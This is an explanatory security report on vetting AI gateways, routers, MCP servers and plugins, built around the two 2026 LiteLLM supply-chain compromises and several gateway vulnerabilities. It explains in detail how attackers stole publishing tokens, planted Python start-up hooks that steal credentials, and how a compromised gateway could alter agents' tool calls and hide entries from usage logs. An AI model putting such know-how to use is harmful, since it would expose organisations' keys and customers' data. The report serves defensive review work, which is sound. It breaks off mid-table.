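# Vetting Third-Party Gateways, Plugins and Libraries That Control AI Systems

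## Gateways, plugins and the path from source code to a running AI system

Vetting third-party software means deciding whether to admit an outside component, setting conditions on its use, and repeating the decision at each update. Organisations did this long before they used AI, but a system built on a large language model adds some new kinds of component, because the model alone can only take in a request and produce an answer. Other programs carry the requests, hold the keys used to bill them, connect the model to databases and mailboxes, and block actions the owner has forbidden. Anyone who controls these programs controls a good part of what the AI system does, and outside companies and open-source projects write much of that software.

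### One request, out and back

A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs models on its own machines and sells access over the network. Customers identify themselves with an API key, a long secret string that works like a password. An organisation with several applications and several providers soon has keys in many places. A gateway is software that stores these keys in one place and passes requests from the applications to the providers. The organisation usually runs the gateway itself. A hosted router is a gateway that an outside company runs. Customers reach it over the network and cannot inspect its code.

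LiteLLM is a self-hosted gateway. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) call it the dominant open-source router and put downloads of its container image at more than 240 million. *Life of a Request*, in LiteLLM's documentation, describes step by step how a request moves through the program.

The application sends its prompt with a virtual key, a credential that the gateway issues and that works only there. The gateway looks up the key, first in a memory cache and then in its database, and checks that it is valid and within its budget. It then applies rate limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server. A routing component picks one of the deployments that offer the requested model. If that deployment fails, the gateway retries on another in the same group. If the whole group fails, the gateway can fall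 back to a different group, so the application may receive an answer from a model it did not request. The gateway translates the request into the provider's format, attaches the real provider key and sends it on. After returning the answer to the application, the gateway records the cost and sends logs to any logging services the operator has connected.

TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser, protects each connection along this path separately, not the whole path from end to end. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) explains that a router ends the client's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider. The prompt, the answer and any tool data are therefore in plain text inside the router while it handles the request. The router has to read this data to translate it. This design also means that an application cannot tell from the outside whether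 it received the provider's exact answer or a substitute.

Gateways rewrite some requests for ordinary reasons. LiteLLM can mask personal data before sending a prompt to the provider, and if a provider does not accept links to images, it downloads the image and sends the contents. A gateway could also make unwelcome changes from the same position. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, add that a gateway chooses the provider, the model and the fallback and also writes the records used to explain and bill those choices. A company with its own gateway can at least compare those records with its providers' invoices, but a customer of a hosted router cannot do so if the router uses its own provider accounts.

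### The tool call inside the answer

The answer may also include a tool call, a structured instruction that a program then carries out, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own. Along with the prompt, the application sends a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model replies with the name of a tool and the arguments to use. The application runs the operation, sends the result back in a new request, and repeats the process until the model gives a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop with an example in which a model calls a weather tool with the argument "Paris". The provider can run a few tools, such as web search, on its own machines.

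Each turn of the loop goes through the gateway again with the tool's output, which might be a source file or rows from a database. Fu and colleagues divide the returning response into the explanation that a developer reads and the payload that the software executes. A small edit to the payload can change what happens on the machine while the explanation still looks sensible.

How much that matters depends on what the tools can reach. An agent is a program that runs the loop over many steps with limited supervision. A coding agent does this on a developer's computer, where it edits files, runs shell commands and installs packages. Xie and colleagues point out that its tool calls carry the developer's authority. The agent is also the last place where a call can be blocked before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has rules that allow a tool without asking, rules that require the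 user's approval, and rules that forbid the tool. It applies the rules that forbid tools first. Fu and colleagues write that most users run coding agents in the most autonomous mode, which approves actions automatically. For those users, blocking a call depends on rules written in advance.

Many tools run as separate programs. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting them to AI applications, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools and data through it. In July, the project behind the standard counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The AI application, which the protocol calls the host, creates a client for each connection. According to Model Context Protocol, the host also controls which connections are permitted and enforces the user's consent. The July version of the standard puts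 the tool's name in a header of each web request, so a gateway between the agent and the server can authorise or block a call without parsing the request body. LiteLLM's gateway can also be used here, with the same virtual keys, in which case the agent reaches both the model and the tools through one program.

| Component | Can read | Can change | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application or agent | User input, answers, tool results | The prompt, the list of tools, the arguments of a call | A tool call, by rule or by asking the user |
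| Gateway or hosted router | Prompts, answers, tool calls and results in plain text; the provider keys it holds | The provider, the model, the request, the answer, the log | A request over budget, over a rate limit or against a content rule |
| Model provider | Everything the gateway forwards | The answer and any tool call in it | The request |
| MCP server | The arguments sent to it; any data its own credentials open | Its tool descriptions, its results, any records it may write to | A call addressed to it |

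### Control plane and data plane

Network engineers distinguish the data plane, which carries traffic, from the control plane, which governs it. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that in a network router, the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. Security guidance uses the terms in a related way. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US standards agency NIST, application data travels on the data plane and decisions about access travel on the control plane. One component makes and logs each decision, another carries it out, and an enforcement point on the traffic path opens or closes the connection.

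In an AI system, the data are prompts, answers and tool results. Control means deciding which provider and whose key to use, which tools to allow, what limits to set and what to log. Products tend to mix the two. *Announcing Componentized Deployments* (Kortam, 2026) describes how a single LiteLLM container both forwards model traffic and manages keys, teams, sign-on and audit logs. For one customer, a dashboard query over two years of usage kept the process so busy that it missed its health check. The system supervising it then shut it down, which also stopped the model traffic. LiteLLM now offers an experimental version that splits these functions into separate services.

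This kind of split helps reliability, but it is a poor guide to what needs vetting. In the multi-region design of LiteLLM's *Global Control Plane*, each regional "data plane" keeps the provider credentials and the master key and enforces the budgets, so a reviewer who went by the product's labels would skip it. It is more useful to define a control-plane component by its function, as software that decides where an AI system's requests go, which credentials and tools it may use, or what is allowed and logged, whatever its vendor calls it.

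Gateways and hosted routers clearly count as components that control an AI system. So does a gateway library, which runs the same routing code inside a single application instead of as a server, so the provider keys sit in that application's memory. An agent framework supplies the loop that sends prompts and executes tool calls, so it can affect which calls run. An MCP server determines what a tool does when a model calls it by name. A plugin extends a program that is already running, such as a code editor or an agent, and usually works with that program's permissions. A connected account is a standing permission for one service to act inside another, as when an AI assistant reads a company mailbox. The customer installs nothing, but the outside company keeps a token that opens the mailbox. Because of this access and control, such components warrant stricter review than an ordinary library.

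### From source code to installation

Apart from hosted services and connected accounts, these components usually arrive as packages, which are bundles of files with a name and a version number. Somebody could alter a package at any stage before anyone installs it.

The path begins in a source repository, often on GitHub, where developers store the code and record every change as a commit. To mark a release, a maintainer attaches a version tag such as "v2.3.0" to one commit. People with write access can later move the tag to different code, so the *Incident Report* from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, advises developers to refer to a commit by its hash, a string computed from the commit itself.

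The build pipeline, often called CI/CD, automatically tests, builds, signs and publishes the software. It commonly runs additional third-party code, such as test tools and security scanners, and may hold the credentials for publishing. The finished file then goes to a registry, a public store from which users download packages or container images. PyPI hosts Python packages, npm hosts JavaScript packages, and Docker Hub hosts container images, which bundle a program with the system files it needs.

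A registry must check who is allowed to upload. The older method uses a publishing token, a stored secret that PyPI describes as long-lived, so a thief can still use a copied token months later. With trusted publishing, the registry instead issues a short-lived credential to a named build workflow, so there is no stored token to steal.

PyPI stores the file that the publisher uploads rather than building the package from the public source code, so the package may contain code that isn't in the repository. Mozilla.ai, which makes a gateway that competes with LiteLLM, stresses in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that reading the repository alone doesn't show what the installer will download. Attackers exploited this possible mismatch between repository and package against LiteLLM in March 2026.

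Digests, signatures and provenance help to close the gap. A digest is a cryptographic hash that identifies the exact contents of a file or image. Changing one byte changes the digest, whereas a version number or an image tag such as "latest" is a name that a person assigned. A signature links a digest to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. It shows that the key's holder, or someone who stole the key, approved those exact bytes, but not that the bytes are harmless. Provenance is evidence of which source, build system and identity produced a published file. It is usually recorded in an attestation, a signed statement of provenance or another claim about the file. PyPI notes that attestations let users notice when a release did not come through the project's normal workflow.

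Installing a package also installs the packages it needs, the packages those need, and so on. A package that is installed only because another package needs it is called a transitive dependency. In a Python gateway, all of this code normally runs in one process with one set of permissions, so a small text parser three levels down can read the same provider keys as the gateway itself. A package's code can run even if the application never calls it, because Python executes code in certain startup files whenever the interpreter starts. Mozilla.ai warns that a malicious package can add such a file just by being installed.

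By default, the same install command can fetch different code from one day to the next. Pinning fixes a dependency to one version or, more strictly, to one digest. A lock file lists every direct and transitive dependency with its exact version and, for security use, its digest. Under PyPI's guidance, the output of `pip freeze` does not count as a lock file because it records names and versions without digests. A waiting period, or dependency cooldown, blocks package versions published less than a set time ago, such as three days, to give others time to find and report malware. Some organisations also run a private mirror, which is their own registry that serves only versions they have vetted.

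### A company of 40 people

An invented example illustrates these terms. A company with 40 employees sells appointment software to veterinary clinics. It runs one gateway on its own server, from a container image that it downloads from a public registry. The gateway holds keys to three model providers. Twelve developers use the same coding agent on their laptops. The company also runs two MCP servers, one that reads and writes the issue tracker and one that answers queries from the customer database, where the clinics keep pet owners' names, addresses and phone numbers.

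Suppose a developer asks the coding agent why one clinic's bookings keep failing. The request goes through the gateway to a provider, and the answer contains a call to the issue tracker. The agent runs it and returns the text of a customer's complaint. The next answer contains a database query, and the resulting rows also go through the gateway to the provider. The session now combines an outsider's text, customers' records and an agent that can run shell commands. Model Context Protocol (2026) noted in a March post that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session and cannot be determined by examining any single server.

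When the company vets its gateway, it approves one version, which it identifies by digest. The approval requires a spending cap on each provider key, no network route from the gateway's server to the customer database, and no prompt text in the logs. The next release will have a different digest and perhaps a few new transitive dependencies, so it needs a new decision. The company has no security staff, so one of its twelve developers has to make that decision, with an afternoon to spend on it.

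## Two compromises of the LiteLLM gateway in 2026

In 2026, attackers twice published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the machines of people who installed them. LiteLLM's public source code contained no malicious code either time. In March, the attackers obtained a publishing token and uploaded their own files to PyPI, bypassing the project's build pipeline. In October, they took control of the pipeline, which then built, signed and published the malicious version as an official release.

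### March: a security scanner in the build pipeline

The March attack began with another project, Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Developers often run it as an automatic step in their pipelines. A group called TeamPCP compromised the ready-made build steps that Trivy publishes for GitHub and used them to harvest credentials from other projects, according to OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP LiteLLM PyPI supply chain attack*. The security company Trend Micro followed the campaign across PyPI, npm, Docker Hub, GitHub and a registry of code-editor extensions, and concluded that the group had not specifically targeted AI software. LiteLLM was still valuable to the attackers because of the keys it stores.

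In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain how a scanner could reach the project's publishing credentials. The pipeline ran on CircleCI, a hosted build service, and all its steps shared one environment. That environment held the credentials for PyPI and two container registries as variables that any program running in it could read. The scan step did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, so it picked up the compromised one. While the scan ran, the malicious code could read credentials that only the publishing step needed.

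With the PyPI token, the attackers no longer needed LiteLLM's repository or pipeline. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC they uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 soon after.

The evidence for this route is good, though partly circumstantial. Dholakia and Jaff present it as their current understanding. StepSecurity, a company that protects build pipelines, found Trivy in LiteLLM's scan script and called it a possible way in. PyPI, whose staff worked with the maintainers afterwards, states without qualification that an API token leaked through Trivy. PyPI also traces a malicious release of telnyx, a library for a telephone and messaging service, to the same exposure. That release stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

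The LiteLLM malware searched developers' machines and servers for nearly every kind of secret they might hold. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* lists environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines), cloud credentials, database passwords, build-pipeline secrets and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to addresses that resembled those of LiteLLM and the security company Checkmarx. Assured (2026) cites an analysis by Endor Labs, another security company, which found that the malware also installed a persistent backdoor and tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers together).

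The attackers had also taken over a GitHub account with broad permissions in the project. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that they used it to deface 15 of the organisation's repositories, delete 182 personal ones and make 70 private ones public. But LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main branch, and people who installed from the GitHub source received clean software.

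### Code that runs whenever Python starts

The two March versions started their malicious code in different ways. In 1.82.7, the code was in the file that runs LiteLLM's proxy server. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that it ran when a program imported (loaded) that part of the package. It stayed inactive on machines where nothing loaded the proxy.

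Version 1.82.8 removed that condition by adding a start-up file. Python keeps installed packages in a folder called `site-packages`. Each time the interpreter starts, a standard module named `site` reads the files in this folder whose names end in `.pth`. These files mostly list extra directories where Python should look for code, but if a line begins with `import`, Python executes it before the user's own program begins.

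The start-up file matters most for people who didn't know they had LiteLLM because an agent framework or an MCP server had installed it as a transitive dependency. The next Python program to run in the same environment starts the malware, and that program could be pip (the standard installer) or the background helper that a code editor runs to check Python files. A separate Python environment on the same computer, with its own `site-packages` folder, would not load the file, but the files in that environment are still at risk because malware that has run once can read any file that the user's account can read.

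The October release used a `.pth` file too, along with `sitecustomize.py`, which Python also loads at every start so that administrators can apply local settings. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, Microsoft's analysis of the October malware (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), describes these files as start-up hooks for stealing credentials and loading further code.

The mechanism also complicates the clean-up. Pip is itself a Python program, so using it to install a good version over the bad one would start the malware again. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean summary of the October incident, therefore tells users to delete the malicious files before running pip.

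### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

A mistake in the March malware led to its discovery. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, the code kept starting new processes until the machine crashed. Users who investigated the crashes found the package and warned others. Boost Security reports that the attackers then used the GitHub account they had taken over to close the public disclosure. The next day, Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) passed the warning and the formal advisory to an open-source security mailing list.

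The sources disagree about how long people could install the two versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocks further installation. PyPI says the first user report came 1 hour 19 minutes after upload and that it acted 1 hour 12 minutes later, with 13 reports in all.

PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI receives the uploads and reports and carries out the quarantine, so it has records of each step. On its timeline, nobody had yet reported the package after 40 minutes. The download count also supports PyPI's figure. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and says LiteLLM usually gets about 1,700 installs a minute. At that rate, all versions together would get about 68,000 installs in 40 minutes, well below the number of malicious downloads alone.

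The difference matters when checking old logs. If the upload took place at 10:39 UTC, the quarantine began at about 13:11 by PyPI's figure. A company that relied on the 40-minute figure would wrongly clear any machine that installed LiteLLM at noon. LiteLLM avoids this error in its own instructions by treating anyone who installed or upgraded with pip between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC as possibly affected. By 16:00, LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages.

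### October: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM announced that it rebuilt its pipeline between the two incidents with isolated steps and trusted publishing, so it no longer stored a long-lived PyPI token. The October attacker reached the pipeline through a different product.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's final account of the attack, traces it to 27 May, when somebody committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for running AI agents that propose changes to code. Staff noticed the error quickly, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation. But they did not revoke the master key, which still worked four and a half months later.

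The platform needed a GitHub token so that its agents could submit their changes. It held a token from GitHub's command-line tool that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. LiteLLM had not given it a restricted token for a separate service account. The platform was therefore a control-plane component itself, with far more authority than its agents needed.

On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the owner's token. GitHub issues such tokens after the user passes two-factor authentication and does not require the second factor again, even for sensitive changes to an organisation or repository. From then on the attacker had owner access to every LiteLLM repository.

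The attacker used this access to collect more credentials. New commits on side branches of internal repositories ran workflows that gathered the secrets available to the build system, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found traces of these workflows for the security company Socket. They ran eleven days before the release, on 10 October, which supports LiteLLM's timeline. The attacker also entered other internal systems and, according to Jensen and Wang, looked mainly for keys to AI model providers.

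### An official release of the attacker's code

LiteLLM publishes its software from a separate release repository, which fetches the code, builds it and sends it to the registries. The attacker first proposed a change that would make this repository fetch the code from a malicious repository. Approval rules blocked the proposal. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and make the change, which left more obvious traces.

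Someone still had to start and approve the release. Normally an authorised engineer starts it, and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule so that it could publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang note that someone with the owner's token could have removed the stricter rule too. They think the attacker used separate accounts to avoid notice in the audit logs.

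The pipeline published version 1.107.0 on PyPI on 21 October at 11:39 UTC, and the container images followed at 11:46. Park credits the first report to the security company Upwind, which posted its analysis as an issue in LiteLLM's public repository. LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00 and had PyPI freeze it by 13:23, after 1 hour and 43 minutes. The images came down from GitHub's container registry at 13:51 and from Docker Hub at 14:20. It was early morning in California, and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to Docker Hub.

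In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found the same malicious files in all seven of the release's package files, which cover Linux, macOS and Windows. The credential stealer took SSH keys, cloud credentials, pipeline secrets, browser passwords and the tokens of AI tools. The backdoor contacted the attacker every hour and could run whatever code it received. The backdoor worked only on Linux and macOS, according to Park, but the stealer also ran on Windows.

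The October malware was also tailored to LiteLLM. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that the malware took the provider keys stored in the gateway. Park explains that if it found the address of the gateway's database, it read the tables that hold these keys. A single infected server could therefore expose the keys to every model provider that an organisation used through LiteLLM.

### How LiteLLM corrected its first account

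Many news reports of the October attack say the attacker got in a different way, because they rely on LiteLLM's first account, from 21 October. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes this account well. LiteLLM had found an unfamiliar user account in an internal LiteLLM gateway that was open to the internet. The company believed that the attacker had entered this gateway, probably through a recently patched vulnerability, and had found engineers' GitHub tokens in its logs. It said that Claude Code sometimes includes such a token in a response, so a gateway that logs responses may log the token.

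Two days later Jensen and Wang replaced this explanation with one involving the exposed master key and the Agent Platform. They call their post the canonical account and say that some earlier statements were inaccurate or incomplete. The later version deserves more weight because it rests on a finished investigation and gives dates that Socket's finding partly confirms. They don't explain how the attacker found the master key.

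The warning about logs may still hold despite the correction. LiteLLM had observed tokens in Claude Code's responses, which is a reason to check what a gateway records even if the October attacker got in another way. According to the first account only, the attacker used a third engineer's GitHub account to delete workflow records, leaving investigators with fewer logs.

### The container images in March and October

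Many organisations run LiteLLM from its official container image and never install the Python package themselves. The two incidents had opposite outcomes for these organisations. In March, LiteLLM reported that the official image was unaffected. The image build uses dependency versions fixed in a requirements file, so it did not fetch the malicious packages from PyPI.

That explanation is sound but incomplete, because the attackers' choices also played a part. The shared build environment held the credentials for publishing container images as well as the PyPI token, and Dholakia and Jaff write that the compromised scanner let the attackers obtain the release credentials. The attackers could perhaps have published a malicious image directly, which fixed dependencies in the official build would not have prevented. LiteLLM checked its earlier images and found them clean.

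In October the official pipeline itself built the malicious images and published them under the new version tag, `v1.107.0`, and under `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. The last three are moving tags, which the project points at a newer image with each release. A server configured to run `latest` could receive the malicious image by restarting and downloading the tag again that morning, without anyone at the organisation deciding to upgrade. A server that identified its image by an older digest would have kept the older image. Enterprise customers, who download from LiteLLM's private registry, were also unaffected.

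### Downloads, victims and stolen accounts

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version for October. It also says that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but download counts cannot establish this. Park points out that they include copies fetched by mirrors and build-system caches. One build server may download the same package dozens of times a day, while a single copy on a company's private mirror may reach hundreds of machines. Wiz took its figure from a service that tracks PyPI, so the count also leaves out people who ran a malicious container image. The 119,000 downloads in March have the same weakness as a measure of infected machines.

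Estimates of the number of victims of the March attack came in August. The security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) presents the exposure as fact in its headline, but its summary says that the releases "may have exposed" credentials from these organisations and from hundreds of thousands of build pipelines.

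CloudSEK reconstructed its figure from stolen data, so it is not a count of confirmed break-ins. A company's domain can appear in that data because malware ran on its machines or because a supplier's configuration file contained one of its addresses. Some of the stolen credentials may have expired before anyone tried them. The two firms' figures are close, which gives some confidence in the estimated scale, but less if both firms worked from the same material.

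There is better evidence that the attackers used stolen credentials. Assured reports that after the March attack, Wiz saw them test secrets and then explore victims' AWS accounts, misuse GitHub workflows and take more data. In some cases the exploration began within 24 hours. In October, Wiz saw the attacker use stolen AWS credentials to check which AI models each account could use, within about four and a half hours of the upload. This fits LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on somebody else's cloud account and leave the owner with the bill. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the October release.

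Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March campaign. Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

### The links in each chain

| Link | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | TeamPCP compromises the Trivy scanner | A master key reaches a public repository on 27 May, and LiteLLM does not revoke it |
| First access | Trivy runs in LiteLLM's pipeline, in an environment that holds the publishing credentials | On 10 October the attacker enters the Agent Platform with the master key |
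| Decisive credential | A long-lived PyPI publishing token | The GitHub token of the organisation's owner |
| Further credentials | Control of a GitHub account, used for defacement and to close the public disclosure | Tokens of two engineers and other secrets from the build system |
| Route to users | Direct upload to PyPI, outside the pipeline | The official pipeline builds and signs code from the attacker's repository |
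| Malicious release | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI | 1.107.0 on PyPI, Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry |
| How the code starts | 1.82.7: when a program loads the proxy; 1.82.8: also whenever Python starts | Whenever Python starts |
| Discovery | Machines crash; first report to PyPI after 1 h 19 min | Upwind reports the release; LiteLLM learns of it after about 1 h 20 min |
| Time available | 2 h 32 min (PyPI's figure) | PyPI 1 h 43 min; GitHub's registry 2 h 4 min; Docker Hub 2 h 33 min |
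| Downloads from PyPI | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| First known use of stolen credentials | Within 24 hours in some cases | Within about 4.5 hours of the upload |

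## Why control-plane components get stricter review

A company with little time for review cannot examine all its software equally closely. The veterinary company's developer has one afternoon, and it makes sense to spend most of it on the gateway even if gateways are no more likely than other software to contain malicious code, because an attacker gains more from a gateway and can hide more easily inside it.

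### What an attacker gains from a gateway

The most obvious thing an attacker gains by breaking into a gateway is credentials. Keeping provider keys in a gateway is often safer than leaving them scattered across applications and laptops, since the company can revoke a key in one place and give its applications virtual keys with small budgets. But a single break-in then exposes all the keys, and stolen credentials can be used to get others. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, the March malware searched for more than 50 categories of secrets and used any AWS credentials it found to request more from Amazon's own stores for passwords and keys. Jensen and Wang traced three GitHub tokens stolen in October to one exposed master key.

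A gateway also handles prompts, answers and tool results in plain text, so an attacker who controls it can read them. The company can replace a stolen key, but it cannot make a pet owner's address secret again. Until the attacker is removed, each request exposes more data, including data that the gateway never stores.

Because a model's answers contain tool calls, whoever controls the gateway also controls the machines that execute those calls. An attacker could change the address an agent downloads a package from, or add a line to a script. Researchers have found hosted routers that tamper with answers in this way.

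The gateway often enforces the spending limits and writes the usage log. Someone who controls it can raise a limit, use a key and leave out the log entry. The company would then depend on other evidence, such as provider invoices, network records and the agents' own logs.

A gateway has all of these properties, while other software has only some. A password manager may hold more credentials, for example, and a mail server reads more private text. A gateway's control over limits and logs makes its other risks worse because it delays the discovery of problems.

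Greater potential harm justifies more review only if the review can find the problem or reduce the harm. In March, the LiteLLM malware was only in the packages on PyPI, so even a careful reader of the public source code would not have found it. A strict review therefore has to examine which keys the component holds and which machines it can contact, as well as its code. Removing an unnecessary key reduces the potential harm even if the reviewer misses the malware.

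### Counting what a compromise can reach

The difference can be large. Suppose the veterinary company serves 200 clinics with 300 pet owners each, so its customer database holds 60,000 records. Suppose also that the developers' agents run 40 database queries a day, each returning 50 rows on average.

The gateway handles 17 credentials. It holds three provider keys, its master key and its database password, and it receives the virtual keys of all 12 developers when they use them.

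With these, an attacker inside the gateway can directly reach five systems: the gateway's server, its database and three provider accounts. Altered tool calls add the 12 laptops, the issue tracker and the customer database, for a total of 19. Reaching those additional 14 depends on how the agents are set up. The attacker needs nothing more if an agent runs commands without asking, but if it asks first, a developer has to approve the altered command.

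An attacker who only reads the traffic collects 2,000 customer rows per working day, some of them repeats, but one who changes a query to request the whole table could get all 60,000 records in one session. The company's rule that the gateway's server has no network route to the customer database doesn't prevent this, because the agent fetches the rows and sends them through the gateway to the model.

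The company also uses a small library that turns a stored date into "Tuesday 8 December" for appointment reminders. It runs the library in a separate process under a dedicated user account, with no keys or network access. The process receives a date and returns a line of text. If the library turns malicious, it can't reach credentials, other systems or customer records. It can still return wrong dates, which would cause some dogs to miss their vaccinations.

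Suppose a developer then installs the same library in the gateway's Python environment to format its log timestamps. Neither program's code has changed, but the library can now reach everything the gateway can.

| Where the date library runs | Credentials | Systems | Customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own process, environment and user account, without network access | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A separate process that uses the gateway's Python environment | 17 | 19 | 60,000 |
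| Inside the gateway's process | 17 | 19 | 60,000 |

Running a library in a separate process doesn't protect the gateway if both processes load packages from the same folder. A malicious library can put a start-up file there, as the LiteLLM malware did, and the file runs the next time the gateway starts.

These counts measure what an attacker could reach, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. They also leave out any further access the 17 credentials might give. But a developer can work them out in half an hour, and they are a better guide to the risk than a package's size or popularity.

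### Packages that share the gateway's process

If a date library inside the gateway can read every key, a rule that singles out the gateway for strict review protects very little, because an attacker can target the least examined package in the same environment. Any policy that consists of a list of important products will therefore not work.

Such a list also fails when other software installs the gateway as a dependency. Trend Micro reports that Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the March malware while testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor that had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. On the same day, several other projects, including the agent frameworks CrewAI and OpenHands, proposed changes to keep the malicious versions out of their installations.

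Companies should base review on privilege and process boundaries instead of product names. The company lists the processes that hold secrets or control other programs, along with every package each process loads, including transitive dependencies. Each package gets the level of review its process requires. The developer then removes packages that the process doesn't need and moves others into processes with less access.

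Separating the smaller process from the gateway is useful only if that process cannot read the gateway's secrets. The process needs its own package folder and its own user account or container. It must not inherit the gateway's environment variables, and it should have only the network access its task requires. Running it in a container provides no useful separation if the container can open the gateway's key file.

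This approach also changes how a company classifies its development tools. Trend Micro points out that vulnerability scanners need broad read access by design. In March, the Trivy scanner ran with access to LiteLLM's publishing credentials, so by this standard it belonged with the project's most sensitive software, even though few people would list a scanner as software that controls an AI system.

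If the gateway loads 150 packages and a developer spends an hour on each, the review takes nearly four working weeks, and the next release requires another. That is impractical, but the company can run automated checks on all 150 and have people review the gateway's own code, its permissions and the changes in each release. The dependencies still get a less thorough review than the gateway. Moving packages out of the gateway reduces the number that can reach the keys, but the company has to place some trust in those that remain.

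### Flaws that attackers exploited in 2026

Attackers can exploit a serious flaw already in a gateway without planting code there. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. It added three LiteLLM flaws between May and September 2026.

MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-42271 in the public list of software vulnerabilities, traces the flaw to a feature that let users preview an MCP server before saving its settings. The preview request could include a command for starting the server, and the gateway ran that command on its own machine with its own permissions. It checked that the caller had a valid key but not whether the caller was an administrator. In the veterinary company, any of the 12 developers' virtual keys would have been enough to take over the gateway, although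 those keys are meant to allow only model requests within a budget.

Attackers needed no key to exploit CVE-2026-42208. When LiteLLM checked a caller's key, it inserted the text it received directly into a database query. *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that an attacker could send part of a query in place of a key, read the gateway's database and possibly change it. This is a SQL injection, one of the oldest kinds of web vulnerability. *LiteLLM Pre-Authentication SQL Injection*, from Uganda's computer emergency team (CERT.UG), warned that a single request could extract the virtual keys, the provider credentials and the gateway's environment variables. Attackers were using the flaw 36 hours after its disclosure.

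CISA gave agencies three days to fix CVE-2026-42208. It gave them two weeks, until 22 June, to fix CVE-2026-42271, according to a copy of the catalogue entry kept by CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's incident response centre. LiteLLM fixed both vulnerabilities in version 1.83.7.

After the March attack, LiteLLM checked its earlier releases for planted code, published a list of clean ones and told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it released a verified update. Every release on that list contained CVE-2026-42271, and those from 1.81.16 onwards also contained the SQL injection, as did 1.83.0, the first release from the rebuilt pipeline. The list was correct about planted code, but a company that followed the advice and then stopped updating was still running an exploitable gateway in May.

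According to MITRE's record, the third LiteLLM flaw in the catalogue, CVE-2026-59822, let a caller with an invented credential fail the key check and still reach the MCP tools behind the gateway. LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.84.0. In July, CISA's assessment in that record showed no known exploitation. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that the flaw was in the catalogue by 2 September, so a reviewer who checked only in July would have missed the change.

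CISA also catalogued a flaw in Starlette, the web framework underneath LiteLLM's server, that same day. The flaw illustrates the objection about dependencies. Starlette rebuilt each request's address from a header that the sender fills in, so a malformed header could make a security check examine one address while the server delivered another. MITRE's *Starlette has missing Host header validation that poisons request.url.path* (2026) gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.5 out of 10. The catalogue entry, which stack.watch's *Host Header Validation Bypass in Starlette* (2026) reproduces, warns that attackers could combine the flaw with CVE-2026-42271. If the Starlette flaw gets an outsider past the key check, the command flaw no longer requires a key, and a score for Starlette alone cannot reflect that.

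| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What it opened | Fixed in | Added by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | No key | The gateway's database and the credentials in it | LiteLLM 1.83.7 | 8 May |
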